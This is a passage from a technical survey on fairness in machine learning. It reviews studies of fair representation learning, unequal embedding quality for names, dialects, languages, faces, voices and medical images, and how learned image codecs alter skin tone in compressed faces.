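| Data set | Representation | AUROC | Demographic-parity gap | Equalised-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Ordinary | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| | Marginal invariance | 0.79 | 0.04 | 0.40 |
| | Class-conditional | 0.86 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| Dutch census | Ordinary | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| | Marginal invariance | 0.71 | 0.01 | 0.31 |
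| | Class-conditional | 0.89 | 0.27 | 0.03 |
| US communities | Ordinary | 0.85 | 0.43 | 0.20 |
| | Marginal invariance | 0.67 | 0.05 | 0.28 |
| | Class-conditional | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| Taiwanese credit | Ordinary | 0.75 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| | Marginal invariance | 0.68 | 0.01 | 0.14 |
| | Class-conditional | 0.75 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| COMPAS | Ordinary | 0.71 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| | Marginal invariance | 0.64 | 0.02 | 0.11 |
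| | Class-conditional | 0.69 | 0.10 | 0.04 |

Marginal invariance nearly closed the demographic-parity gap on every data set, but it reduced AUROC by between 0.07 and 0.19 and widened the equalised-odds gap on every data set except COMPAS. Class-conditional invariance narrowed the equalised-odds gap on every data set except US communities, where the test set was very small, and it reduced accuracy only slightly.

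The increase in the equalised-odds gap depends heavily on the cut-off between positive and negative predictions. For the table, Parikh and colleagues chose the cut-off that maximised the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate on separate data. With the usual cut-off of 0.5, the gap on Adult was 0.06 under marginal invariance, compared with 0.39 for the ordinary model, and marginal invariance widened the gap only on the Dutch census. The smaller gap on Adult is weak evidence in favour of marginal invariance, though, because the model then predicted few high incomes for anyone, and accuracy fell from 84% to 78%.

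The results for class-conditional invariance are also inconsistent. The main table reports an average equalised-odds gap of 0.08 on Adult, but a table of individual runs, which the paper describes as the same experiment, gives gaps of 0.41 to 0.48. The individual runs also show no improvement over the ordinary model on the Dutch census and little or none on the Taiwanese credit records. Other tables in the paper agree with the lower averages, so the individual runs may come from different settings. Until the discrepancy is resolved, the evidence for class-conditional invariance is weaker than the main table suggests.

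If the aim is demographic parity in a single decision, altering the whole representation lowers predictive performance more than necessary. On the Dutch census, Parikh and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.81 when they matched only the distributions of the final scores, and 0.71 when they enforced marginal invariance of the representation. The demographic-parity gap was about the same for both methods.

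### Results on chest X-rays

The 60 X-ray runs covered edema and cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart), with sex as the group. Parikh and colleagues again widened the difference in outcome rates, this time by removing half of the images of women with each condition. Sex was almost perfectly predictable from the ordinary models' representations (AUROC 0.98). The strongest marginal removal reduced this to 0.62 for edema and 0.64 for cardiomegaly, so removal was far from complete.

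Diagnosis hardly suffered, with AUROC falling from 0.84 to 0.83 for edema and from 0.85 to 0.84 for cardiomegaly. Unlike on most of the tabular data, the equalised-odds gap shrank. But the strongest setting did not shrink it most:

| Equalised-odds gap | Edema | Cardiomegaly |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 0.102 | 0.092 |
| Marginal invariance, medium strength | 0.019 | 0.010 |
| Marginal invariance, strongest | 0.048 | 0.051 |
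| Class-conditional invariance, strongest | 0.016 | 0.014 |

A likely explanation is that the ordinary model gave men higher scores than women with the same diagnosis. Removing a moderate amount of group information would cancel most of that difference, while removing more would push women's scores too high.

The predicted risks fit this explanation. Edema appeared in 20.5% of women's test images and 30.9% of men's. After the strongest marginal removal, the average predicted risk was about 27% for women and 28% for men, so the model overestimated women's risk by about 7 percentage points and underestimated men's by about 3. The ordinary model was accurate to within about 1 point for each sex. Class-conditional invariance produced the same kind of errors, about 5 points for women and 2 for men. A doctor who used these predictions to treat every patient above a fixed level of risk would treat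 too many women and too few men.

### How equal averages burden the smaller group

Linear removal methods make the groups' average representations equal, which changes a small group's values more than a large group's. Kariotakis and Konar (2026), in *FairProp*, analyse this for graph neural networks, which compute an embedding for each person in a network partly from the embeddings of that person's contacts. The smallest total squared change that equalises the averages is

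$$x_i^{*}=x_i+\bar x-\bar x_a,$$

where $x_i$ is person $i$'s value, $\bar x_a$ is the average for that person's group and $\bar x$ is the average for everyone. Each group moves to the overall average, which lies much closer to the larger group's.

Suppose a minority of 100 people has an average of 0 and a majority of 900 has an average of 10. Moving both groups' averages to the overall average of 9 raises every minority member's value by 9 and lowers every majority member's by 1. The squared change is 81 for each minority member and 1 for each majority member. Moving both averages to 5 instead would give everyone a squared change of 25, but it would raise the total for all 1,000 people from 9,000 to 25,000.

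The same arithmetic applies to the group averages under LEACE, because LEACE also leaves the overall average unchanged. Records within a group can move by different amounts, since LEACE adjusts each record according to how strongly it suggests one group or the other.

Kariotakis and Konar conclude that the minority bears almost all the loss of usefulness. Their proof covers only how far the values move, and moving values further does not always make predictions worse. Adding 9 to every minority member's value leaves their order unchanged, so a lender comparing applicants within that group would lose nothing. The harm arises when a later model treats a corrected 9 in the minority as equivalent to a corrected 9 in the majority, although the original values were 0 and 10.

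Their own method equalises the averages after every step in which the network combines people's embeddings with those of their contacts, instead of once at the end. The embeddings of people with many contacts in the other group then move less than those of people with few. On a network of 30,000 credit customers, the method cut the demographic-parity gap from 3.5 to 0.4 percentage points and reduced accuracy only from 80.9% to 80.8%. The accuracy figures cover all customers together, so they do not show whether the younger or older group lost more accuracy.

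### Biased labels and shortcuts

The error limit assumes that the recorded outcomes are correct. Suppose half of each group has a disease, but doctors have recorded it in 50% of group A and only 30% of group B. If a model predicts the disease at the same rate in both groups, the two groups' error rates, measured against the records, will add up to at least 20 percentage points. This limit doesn't apply when errors are measured against who is actually ill, because the true rates are equal. Testing the model on the faulty records would count some of its correct diagnoses as mistakes.

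This is the best case for marginal removal, but it requires knowing that the true rates are equal. If the disease affects 50% of A and 40% of B, equal rates of diagnosis would still force errors. Removal also cannot identify which patients the doctors missed. If they mostly missed people with unusual symptoms, a model trained on their records may keep missing those people and diagnose others in B instead. Class-conditional invariance does not correct these faulty labels, because it compares people with the same recorded diagnosis, so a model that reproduced the doctors' records exactly would satisfy it.

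The other good case for removal is when a model uses a shortcut, relying on a feature linked to the group because it happened to predict the outcome in the training data. *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks* (Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of diagnosing skin lesions. The diagnosis should depend on the pixels showing the lesion and, given those, not on skin pigmentation. Pigmentation may still help predict the training labels if the disease looks different across groups, is more common in one group's images, or was labelled differently by doctors depending on the group.

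Jones and colleagues prove that removal can help only if this relationship changes between training and use. An ideal ordinary model would use pigmentation only if it improved predictions on the training data, so otherwise there would be nothing to remove. When the model does use pigmentation and new patients resemble the training patients, removing it would discard useful information. Jones and colleagues argue that this explains why earlier comparisons, which mostly tested models on data like their training data, found no consistent benefit.

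Real models, unlike ideal ones, may store more group information than they need. In the X-ray experiments, class-conditional invariance cut the AUROC for recovering sex from 0.98 to about 0.6 but lowered diagnostic AUROC by only about 0.01, so most of the information that made sex easy to recover was not needed for diagnosis. Parikh and colleagues therefore recommend limiting group information to what accurate prediction requires, instead of trying to eliminate it. *Robust Machine Learning by Transforming and Augmenting Imperfect Training Data* (2023) also reports theory and experiments suggesting that fair representations can make models somewhat more robust when conditions change. It notes, however, that training them usually requires demographic labels and that performance gaps may remain in later predictions.

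A model's representation can reveal a patient's group through a relevant symptom, so revealing the group does not prove that the model uses a shortcut. A more direct test is to change only the group-related feature and see whether the prediction changes. This is fairly easy to imagine for skin pigmentation in a photograph. It is much harder for sex in a chest X-ray, because changing a patient's sex would also change their anatomy and perhaps how the disease appears, and someone has to decide which of those differences should count.

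## Unequal quality in embeddings of words, faces, voices and medical images

Researchers judge most embeddings by whether they separate different people or words, whether each item's nearest neighbours are correct, and how accurate predictions made from the embeddings are for each group.

Low quality is a separate problem from stereotyped associations, such as women's names lying closer to words about family than to words about careers. More training data can improve the quality of embeddings while strengthening these stereotypes. In *Low Frequency Names Exhibit Bias and Overfitting in Contextualizing Language Models*, Wolfe and Caliskan (2021) found that the women's names most common in BERT's training data were also the ones it associated most strongly with family.

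### Names and places that models rarely see

A language model learns a word's meaning from the sentences around it, so it learns less about words it rarely sees. Rare words also tend to be split up before they reach the model. A tokeniser divides text into tokens, which are entries in a fixed vocabulary, and usually only common words have a token of their own. BERT's tokeniser, for example, splits "Andorra" into "And" and "orra".

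Wolfe and Caliskan studied 3,757 American first names in four language models. In Wikipedia, part of BERT's training text, white men's names appeared a median of 28,455 times, compared with 1,566 for Black women's names. BERT had a single token for 62% of the white men's names and 8% of the Black women's. In their table, GPT-2 had a single token for 54.1% of the Black women's names and 53.5% of the white men's, although they write that white men's names were the most likely to be single tokens in every model.

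They then put every name into the same 1,000 sentences, such as "I saw Taylor last week", and compared each name's vectors across the sentences. The vectors of rare names changed less from one sentence to the next, with rank correlations between −0.52 and −0.76. Wolfe and Caliskan concluded that the models had overfitted rare names to the few contexts they had seen. That conclusion relied on a second measurement of how much each name's vector changed inside the model, but a programming error had distorted it. Wolfe (2022) reports in *Erratum to 2021.emnlp-main.41* that this measurement's correlation with name frequency was no longer statistically significant after the correction. Rare names do vary less with context, but the reason is unclear. It may be partly that the second piece of a split name always has the same first piece beside it.

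In *Richer Countries and Richer Representations*, Zhou, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022) compared BERT's embeddings of country names using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. Among countries whose names are a single token, the rarest tenth had an average similarity of 0.610 to one another, compared with 0.582 for the most common tenth. That difference is small, and frequency explained only 8% of the variation in how similar a country was to the others. But a cut-off can magnify it. France had a similarity of at least 0.7 with 21 other countries and Haiti with 59, so a search using that cut-off would confuse Haiti with many more places.

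BERT was also worse at filling in a missing country name in a Wikipedia sentence when the country was rarely mentioned in its training text. It got 42% right for common names and 26% for rare ones. A country's frequency in the training text correlated strongly with its GDP (0.82), so the countries BERT did worse on were mostly poorer.

If BERT splits countries' names into several tokens, how alike those countries look depends on how the analyst combines the token vectors. When Zhou and colleagues averaged the vectors, countries with split names looked more alike than countries with single-token names (0.668 against 0.628). When they used only the first vector, countries with split names looked less alike (0.589 against 0.625).

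### Names in current retrieval models

Search engines and chatbots often use text embeddings to find relevant documents. *What is in a name?* (2025) reports that several embedding models gave shared names too much weight when comparing stories, apparently more than they gave a shared plot. It proposes anonymising texts before embedding them, which would not suit a search for a particular person. The distortion is a fairness problem only if some groups' names cause more of it than others'.

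Kong (2026), in *Token-Level Diagnostics for Name-Bias Audits in Late-Interaction Retrieval*, tested this with ColBERTv2, a retrieval model that keeps a separate vector for each token. If $q_i$ are the query's vectors and $d_j$ the document's, the document's score is

$$S=\sum_i\max_j q_i^{\top}d_j.$$

Each query token contributes its best match in the document to the score. Kong changed only the first name in short professional profiles, for example from Neha to Jasmine, and compared the profiles' scores for queries such as "Who is an experienced doctor?" In a small comparison, swapping names changed the score by 11.4% on average, while swapping in invented strings changed it by 13.7% and changing numbers changed it by 1.5%.

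The model therefore reacts to a new name about as much as to a meaningless word. Race and gender labels explained about 11% of the variation in how names affected one part of the score, and letter combinations about 13%. Because spelling and group are correlated, the test cannot separate their effects. It does show that a name can shift a profile's score considerably, which could decide which of several similar candidates appear in a search.

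### Dialect

In *Retrieval Sensitivity to Identity Signals in Queries*, Tang, Deas and colleagues (2026) compared health questions written in African American Language (AAL) with questions in what they call White Mainstream English. Each retrieval model searched 112,165 replies for the doctor's original reply to a question. The score for each question is 1 divided by the rank of the right reply, so first place scores 1 and second place scores 0.5. A gap of 0.05 in the average score would result if the right reply slipped from first to second place for one question in ten.

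In one of the two main tests, software added AAL features to 4,999 mainstream questions. The other compared 647 real AAL questions with 659 real mainstream ones from different patients. A language model also rewrote the real AAL questions in mainstream English.

| Retrieval model | Gap, software-altered questions | Gap, real questions | Gain from rewriting AAL questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| BGE-large | 0.050 | 0.034 | 0.032 |
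| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 0.023 | 0.077 | −0.005 |
| Llama-Nemotron-8B | 0.051 | 0.091 | 0.044 |
| Octen-Embedding-8B | 0.027 | 0.062 | −0.004 |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-large | 0.040 | 0.064 | 0.000 |
| BM25 (matches words, no embedding) | 0.024 | 0.040 | 0.023 |

Every model did worse on AAL questions in both tests, and all the gaps were statistically significant except BGE's on the real questions. But neither test isolates the effect of dialect. The software made errors a speaker would not make, such as changing "my" to "for me" and switching from "I" to "she". The real questions differed in content and length. All the mainstream ones had at least 119 characters, while the AAL ones included "bipolar type 2 can be cure?", and a question that short gives a retrieval model much less to match.

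The last column helps separate these explanations, because rewriting a question changes its wording but not the patient or the right reply. Rewriting helped BGE, Llama-Nemotron and BM25, so wording seems to matter for them. Results for the other three models barely changed, which suggests that most of their gap on real questions comes from something other than dialect. The rewriting could also have lost medical details, hiding some of the benefit.

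*The Dialect Tax* (2026) found that a current embedding model gave matched texts in two dialects high similarity scores, higher than those for translations of the same text. Retrieval can still get worse when the dialect changes. Suppose the right reply has a similarity of 0.80 to a question and the closest wrong reply has 0.79. Changing the question's dialect might shift these to 0.780 and 0.785, which would move the right reply to second place even though the two versions of the question are still very similar.

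Better retrieval would not remove every dialect gap. In tests of AI agents that handle email, *Lost in the Request* (2026) found that dialect lowered performance even when the agent had retrieved the right evidence. The tests used text with as many dialect features as possible, so they represent a worst case.

### Languages that need more tokens

Tokenisers build their vocabularies from sequences that are frequent in a large collection of text. If a language makes up little of that text, few of its words get their own tokens, so the same sentence takes more tokens. *The Indic Token Tax in 2026* (Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam, 2026) counts tokens for 2,009 sentences translated into the languages of India. The table shows how many tokens some of these languages need for each English token. The last column gives the results for a tokeniser from Sarvam, an Indian AI company.

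| Language | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | Sarvam-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 4.78 | 1.57 | 1.31 |
| Bengali | 5.90 | 1.72 | 1.21 |
| Mizo | 1.96 | 1.81 | 1.78 |
| Odia | 12.48 | 5.01 | 1.43 |
| Santali | 12.76 | 13.72 | 1.81 |

OpenAI's newer tokeniser has twice the vocabulary, which helped Hindi and Bengali greatly but did not help Santali. The Sarvam column shows that the languages themselves are not the obstacle. Script does not fully explain the gap either, since Mizo uses the Latin alphabet and still needs almost twice as many tokens as English. *Measuring the Tokenization Premium* (2026) found that Yoruba, also written in the Latin alphabet, needed the most extra tokens of the languages it tested on GPT-4o's tokeniser.

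*Measuring the Tokenization Premium* suggests that commercial providers have invested more in non-English languages than developers of open models have, partly because Bengali needed 1.56 times as many tokens as English with GPT-4o and about 4.5 times as many with two open models. But Arimbur and colleagues found ratios of 1.95 for Mistral-Nemo and 1.21 for Sarvam-30B, which are both open. The difference seems to depend more on which languages the developer had in mind than on whether the model is open.

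Extra tokens cost money because providers charge by the token, and they also use up a model's input limit. An English sentence in this test averages 26 tokens with GPT-4o's tokeniser, so a model limited to 512 tokens could process about 20 sentences in English, four in Odia and one in Santali. Under that limit, an embedding of a long document would omit most of it. With GPT-4's tokeniser, people could avoid much of the cost by typing their language in Latin letters, which took between a quarter and half as many tokens, but they would have to adapt to the software.

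It is harder to show that extra tokens make the embeddings worse. *The Token Tax* (2025) compared tokens per word with accuracy on exam questions for ten models and five subjects. More tokens per word were associated with lower accuracy in all 50 comparisons, though only 24 were statistically significant. Languages with many tokens per word also tend to have little training data, which could lower accuracy by itself.

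*Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) changed only how text was split into tokens. Three Qwen3 models had to find a sentence's translation by comparing embeddings, and they did worse when words were split at random or into single characters. Splitting therefore affects embeddings, but some of the loss may come from unfamiliarity, because the models were trained on text split in the usual way. The losses were largest in well-resourced European languages, while Yoruba was difficult however it was split, so a better tokeniser alone would probably not be enough for Yoruba.

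Aligning the vocabularies of different languages can reduce the number of tokens. *Parallel Tokenizers* (2025) did this and used an average of 0.32 fewer tokens per word in low-resource languages than an ordinary multilingual tokeniser.

### Faces packed too closely together

A face-recognition system may treat two photographs as the same person if their embeddings are closer than a set threshold. If it uses the same threshold for everyone but places one group's faces slightly closer together than another's, the first group can have many more false matches.

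Suppose that the distances between photographs of different people follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.10, centred on 1.40 in group A and 1.30 in group B, and that the system declares a match when the distance is below 1.00. This threshold is four standard deviations below group A's average, so the system falsely matches about 1 pair in 31,600. It is only three below group B's average, so the rate there is about 1 in 740. A 7% difference in average distance therefore makes false matches about 43 times as common in group B.

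The consequences are greater when the system compares a photograph with a whole database. If it searches 1,000 people from the same group, none of whom is the person in the photograph, the chance of at least one false match is about 3% in group A and 74% in group B.

Setting a separate threshold for each group is one remedy, but it can have a drawback. Suppose distances between photographs of the same person average 0.60 in both groups, with a standard deviation of 0.15.

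| | A, threshold 1.00 | B, threshold 1.00 | B, threshold 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| False matches | 1 in 31,600 | 1 in 740 | 1 in 31,600 |
| False rejections | 0.4% | 0.4% | 2.3% |

The lower threshold gives B the same rate of false matches as A, but the system rejects six times as many legitimate users from B. Using 0.90 for everyone would impose those extra rejections on both groups. A separate threshold can fully correct the problem only if all of B's distances, including those between photographs of the same person, are smaller than A's by the same factor. In that case the model separates B's faces just as well, but on a smaller scale. Using separate thresholds also requires identifying each person's group first.

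An average over everyone can hide the problem. If B makes up a tenth of the comparisons in this example, the overall rate of false matches is 1 in 6,100, even though B accounts for more than 80% of them. *Why Aggregate Accuracy is Inadequate for Evaluating Fairness* (Alsayed, 2026) makes a similar argument about police use of face recognition. Pairing people at random also makes a test underestimate false matches within a group, because many of the pairs will differ in sex or ethnicity and be easy to tell apart.

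The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran a large test of commercial face recognition algorithms in 2019. With good-quality photographs, false matches were most common among people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and least common among people from Eastern Europe. Rates often differed between countries by a factor of 100. Women had more false matches than men, but the difference was smaller than between countries. Several algorithms from Chinese developers had low rates for East Asian faces, which suggests that training data affect how well a model tells members of a group apart. The algorithms are now seven years old, so these figures do not describe current systems.

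### Voices: when content and speaker overlap

A speech embedding contains information about both what someone said and who said it. *When Entanglement Lower-Bounds Disparity* (Shamsaie and Modarressi, 2026) argues that groups get unequal results when these two kinds of information share directions in the embedding.

Suppose speech embeddings have two dimensions, and a later model extracts the content of each recording by projecting its embedding onto a line. Two accent groups say the same sentences, but their average embeddings are a distance $\delta$ apart, in a direction at an angle $\theta$ to the line. Their average outputs then differ by $\delta\cos\theta$, which is zero if that direction is perpendicular to the line.

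With more dimensions, Shamsaie and Modarressi find the $m$ directions that best distinguish sentences and the $m$ that best distinguish voices, with $m=8$ in their tests. They match up the two sets of directions, starting with the closest pair, and average $\cos^2\theta$ over the pairs. This average, $\Lambda$, is the leakage, which is 0 when the two sets are perpendicular and 1 when they coincide. If $D$ is the difference between two groups' average outputs, they prove that

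$$\mathbb{E}[D^2]\;\ge\;\rho^2\,\frac{\delta^2}{m}\,\Lambda,$$

where $\rho^2$ is the share of the later model's squared weights that lies in the content directions.

The result assumes that the embedding is a sum of separate parts for content, voice, speaking style and noise. It also assumes that the groups differ only in voice and say the same things in the same styles. The average on the left is over random choices of the later model and of the direction in which the groups differ. A particular pair of groups could therefore differ in a direction with no effect on the content, even if leakage is high.

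One of Shamsaie and Modarressi's assumptions also conflicts with their model. They first rescale the embedding so that every direction has the same variance, but in the model, a direction that carries both content and voice has more variance than one that carries only content. No embedding with leakage can therefore fit the model exactly. The formula still holds, because its proof uses only the angles between the directions.

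$D$ measures a difference in average output, not in accuracy. Two groups can have the same average output even if a noisier signal causes more errors for one of them.

### Testing and repairing speech models

Shamsaie and Modarressi held content constant by using a speech synthesiser to produce 120 sentences in 24 voices and ten styles. The voices covered two genders, three age bands and four accents. They then tested ten open speech encoders, the networks that turn recordings into embeddings. Leakage ranged from 0.29 in WavLM to 0.56 in Parakeet and correlated at 0.93 with the measured differences in output. The correlation is partly built in because the formula links the same two quantities.

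The gap between accents in how well the embeddings distinguished sentences is more informative, because the theorem does not cover it. Across the ten encoders, this gap has a correlation of about 0.94 with leakage, calculated from the published figures. The gap between men and women in recognising speaking style has a correlation of about −0.4 with leakage, though that gap should depend more on the overlap between voice and style.

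Two closed voice assistants were also less accurate for Mandarin-accented voices than for General American ones. OpenAI's gpt-realtime-2 fell from 93.8% of questions answered correctly to 88.1%, so its error rate almost doubled. Google's gemini-3.1-flash-live fell from 94.6% to 89.8%. Because a single synthesiser made all the voices, flaws in how it renders an accent could explain part of these gaps. However, the encoders ranked in nearly the same order on 60 hours of real speech as on the synthetic voices.

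The repair, called ORCA, adds a small network after the unchanged encoder. This network learns separate outputs for content, voice and style, with a penalty when their directions overlap. Its training batches contain equal numbers of clips from each voice. On WavLM, ORCA cut leakage from 0.29 to 0.08 and the accent gap from 0.041 to 0.019. Leakage fell by 72%, but the lower limit on the typical difference depends on the square root of leakage, so it fell by only 47%.

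The improvement carried over to recordings of real accents. With ORCA, the share of words that a simple recogniser got wrong fell from 16.1% to 14.9% for the best-served accent and from 28.7% to 23.5% for the worst-served. The gap between them narrowed, and every accent group improved. Some of the gain may come from extra training on varied voices, because ORCA's training data included labelled real speech as well as the synthetic clips. ORCA also reduced leakage in Whisper, a widely used speech recogniser, but it does not change Whisper's own transcriptions.

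### Medical images

Hospitals increasingly train small classifiers on the embeddings of a foundation model, a large network trained on many images. If the embeddings lose details that matter for diagnosing one group, every classifier trained on them may be less accurate for that group. But a gap in accuracy may also arise because a disease is harder to see in some patients. As with excess loss, researchers can use a comparison to help separate these causes, by training another model directly on the images and checking whether its gap is smaller.

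Glocker, Jones and colleagues compared a foundation model with a model trained directly on the images in *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models* (2023), using 127,118 chest X-rays. They reduced each model's embeddings to a few dimensions and compared their distributions across sexes and races. The distributions differed significantly in 10 of 12 comparisons for the foundation model and in 4 of 12 for the other model. Classifiers using the foundation model performed about 7% worse for women than their average across all groups at recognising X-rays with no abnormality, and about 11% worse for Black patients at detecting fluid around the lungs.

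A later study, *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), compared radiologists with models that learn from X-rays and written reports. The models missed disease in groups such as women and Black patients more often than the radiologists did, and the problem was worse for Black women. Missed diagnoses also depend on the cut-off between positive and negative predictions, so a different cut-off might remove some of this gap.

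### Balanced data and worst-group training

Adding data does not help much if the new data have the same imbalance. Zhou and colleagues found that a multilingual version of BERT, trained on Wikipedia in 104 more languages, still predicted the names of poor countries correctly only 15% of the time, compared with 29% for rich ones. They had more success training BERT on another 1,000 sentences about each of 20 chosen countries, which raised its accuracy by 13% for those countries but lowered it by 3% for the others. If these are percentage points and all 134 countries count equally, average accuracy fell slightly.

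The speech experiments separate balanced sampling from changes to the embedding's geometry:

| Version of WavLM | Leakage | Accent gap |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.29 | 0.041 |
| ORCA without the overlap penalty | 0.21 | 0.034 |
| ORCA without balanced sampling | 0.10 | 0.029 |
| Full ORCA | 0.08 | 0.019 |

Balanced sampling hardly affected leakage but still reduced the accent gap, so it seems to help in a way that the theorem does not describe.

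Designers who cannot collect more data can give each example from a small group more weight during training. This may do little for a large network that already fits every training example, because almost no error is left to reweight. Worst-group training, which keeps raising the weight of whichever group has the largest loss, can fail for the same reason.

Sagawa, Koh and colleagues showed in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) that worst-group training worked much better when they also stopped the network from fitting the training data too closely. Accuracy for the worst-served group then rose by 10 to 40 percentage points on two image tasks and one language task, while average accuracy stayed high. One task was to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities, where blond men were the rare group. These tests measured final predictions, so they do not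 show whether the embeddings would also work better for other tasks.

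## Lossy compression of face images

Most photographs go through lossy compression before a model embeds them or a person looks at them. The encoder and decoder together are called a codec. Engineers wrote the rules of older codecs, such as JPEG, by hand. In a learned codec, the encoder and decoder are neural networks, as in an autoencoder, so what they keep depends on their training images.

### How a learned codec works

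The encoder converts an image $x$ into a list of numbers. Quantisation then rounds each number to one of a limited set of values, which permanently discards detail and produces the quantised code $\hat z$. A lossless step writes this code as bits, using shorter strings for more common values. A value that occurs half the time takes about one bit, and one that occurs a sixteenth of the time takes about four. The decoder turns the code into the reconstructed image $\hat x$.

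Training adjusts the networks to minimise

$$D(x,\hat x)+\lambda R(\hat z),$$

where $D$ is the distortion, usually the mean squared error over the pixels, and $R$ is the bitrate. The weight $\lambda$ acts as the price of a bit, so a higher $\lambda$ gives smaller files and less accurate images. Engineers usually quote bitrate in bits per pixel (bpp). At 0.02 bpp, a photograph of 64 by 64 pixels takes up about 82 bits, the space of ten letters of plain text.

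### Why a decoder short of bits returns a common face

Suppose skin brightness is 200 in 90% of the training faces and 100 in the rest. If the code contains nothing about brightness, the decoder minimises squared error by giving every face the average brightness, 190. The lighter faces are then off by 10 and the darker ones by 90.

The codec could instead record which of the two brightness values is right. This takes 0.47 bits per face on average and removes an average squared error of 900. At $\lambda=2{,}000$, those bits add about 940 to the loss, so the total is lower if the codec leaves brightness out. If the two values were equally common in training, recording the right one would take a full bit, adding 2,000 to the loss, but would remove an error of 2,500, so the codec would keep the information. At $\lambda=3{,}000$, even the codec trained on balanced data would drop brightness and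 return every face at 150.

A decoder that picks the likeliest answer instead of an average can treat a minority even worse. Jalal, Karmalkar and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness for Image Generation with Uncertain Sensitive Attributes*, give an example in which 80% of pictures show dogs and 20% show cats. The pictures are so blurred that none fits a cat more than twice as well as it fits a dog. The probability of a dog is therefore always at least

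$$\frac{0.8}{0.8+0.2\times 2}=\frac23 .$$

The most accurate decoder draws a dog every time. It is right for 80% of the pictures and wrong for every cat.

### What nine codecs did to faces

In *Gone With the Bits*, Qiu, Nichani and colleagues (2025) tested nine learned codecs on faces at very low bitrates. They trained the codecs on three photo datasets, with all images reduced to 64 by 64 pixels. In CelebA, more than 70% of the faces are white. FaceARG has a roughly equal mix of four racial groups, and FairFace a balanced mix of seven.

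The test photographs came from Racial Faces in the Wild (RFW), which labels faces as African, Asian, Caucasian or Indian. It also has labels for skin type (from 1, the lightest, to 6, the darkest), eye type, hair type, hair colour, lip shape and nose shape. Qiu and colleagues trained a classifier for each feature and compared its accuracy on the reconstructed faces of each racial group.

For a codec called Joint, trained on CelebA, two standard pixel measures were nearly identical across the groups at every bitrate. LPIPS, which compares features that a neural network extracts from the images, was only slightly worse for African faces. Yet as the bitrate fell, the skin-type classifier's accuracy dropped sharply for African faces and stayed fairly stable for the others. The reconstructed African faces looked lighter. Gaps also grew for hair type and eye type, with Asian faces losing the most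 accuracy on eye type, but stayed small for hair colour, lips and nose. The other eight codecs showed the same pattern to varying degrees.

Qiu and colleagues asked 100 people to judge the skin type in 60 original photographs of African faces, and another 100 to judge versions compressed to about 0.02 bpp. Accuracy was 32% lower on the compressed faces, which people tended to see as lighter than the originals. This confirms that the skin tone changed, but the test used only one codec, and it included no faces from other groups, so it doesn't show whether the change was greater for African faces.

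### How equal pixel error can hide a change of skin tone

Squared error ignores whether a pixel is too bright or too dark. If every pixel in two reconstructed faces is off by 10 levels of brightness, the mean squared error is 100 for both. One face may have half its pixels too bright and half too dark, which makes the image grainy but keeps the average skin tone right. The other may have every pixel too bright, which makes the person look lighter.

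Excess loss has the same problem, because it is a difference between two squared errors. A min-max method that equalised squared error or excess loss across groups could still blur one group's faces and change another group's skin colour. An audit of a codec therefore needs a measure of the specific change that might cause harm, such as average skin colour or people's judgements of skin colour.

### Differences between types of codec

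Five of the nine codecs are variational autoencoders adapted for compression. HiFiC adds an adversary, a network trained to distinguish reconstructed images from real ones. The other three are versions of CDC, which uses diffusion, a method that produces an image by removing noise in many steps.

The diffusion codecs had the largest skin-type gaps and HiFiC the smallest, but the order was reversed for eye type. No type of codec was fairest for every feature, so choosing one to protect African faces could make results worse for Asian faces. HiFiC is the only adversarial codec in the test and the diffusion codecs all share one design, so the differences may come from these particular models rather than from the type of codec.

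Qiu and colleagues compared the gaps with a measure of how closely the reconstructed images resembled real photographs overall. Above 0.1 bpp, less realistic images tended to have larger gaps, but below that the relationship was erratic. They conclude that the diffusion codecs combine high realism with a strong skin-type bias. This could be especially misleading, because viewers cannot tell from a sharp, natural-looking face that its skin tone is wrong.

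### The search for a cause

Training Joint on FaceARG, a balanced dataset, instead of CelebA narrowed the skin-type gap at intermediate bitrates, but not below about 0.1 bpp. Training on FairFace, which is also balanced, did not narrow the gap and sometimes widened it. Qiu and colleagues suggest that FairFace's more varied poses make its faces harder to compress, and that features such as skin type remain unbalanced within each racial group.

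They then trained codecs only on the African faces in FaceARG. This reduced the skin-type errors of one codec, GaussianMix-Attn, but had no significant effect on the others. Their explanation is that a codec still favours the most common skin type within the group. In RFW, 58% of African faces have type 5 skin and 39% have type 6.

That explanation does not fit their usual scoring well. They accept any predicted skin type that makes up at least 5% of the person's racial group. Types 5 and 6 both count as correct for an African face, so a shift from type 6 to type 5 would not count as an error. The measured drop must come from faces that the classifier assigned to type 4 or lighter.

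Training GaussianMix-Attn only on African faces with type 6 skin made the reconstructions look closer to the originals and reduced the classifier's errors. However, the training and test photographs both came from RFW, so some of the improvement could come from similarities other than race and skin type.

Even then, the classifier labelled 30% of the type 6 faces as type 3. To see whether blur was responsible, Qiu and colleagues blurred original photographs without compressing them. The classifier again mistook many type 6 faces for type 3. It reassigned more than 30% of African faces to a skin type that is rare in their group, compared with at most 6% of faces in the other groups.

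Part of the measured gap comes from the classifier and the scoring. Type 3 is common among the Asian, Caucasian and Indian faces, so a classifier that defaults to type 3 on blurred images would usually be marked correct for them and wrong for African faces. The human ratings show that the codec also changed the faces themselves, although people's accuracy fell less than the classifier's.

The paper also describes the classifiers' training inconsistently. According to the main text, they were trained on original photographs, but according to an appendix, they were trained on reconstructed ones, separately for each codec and bitrate. The difference affects how to interpret the errors, because a classifier trained on originals may fail when compressed images differ from its training data. If one trained on reconstructions still fails, the codec has probably discarded the information needed for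 classification.

### JPEG and face recognition

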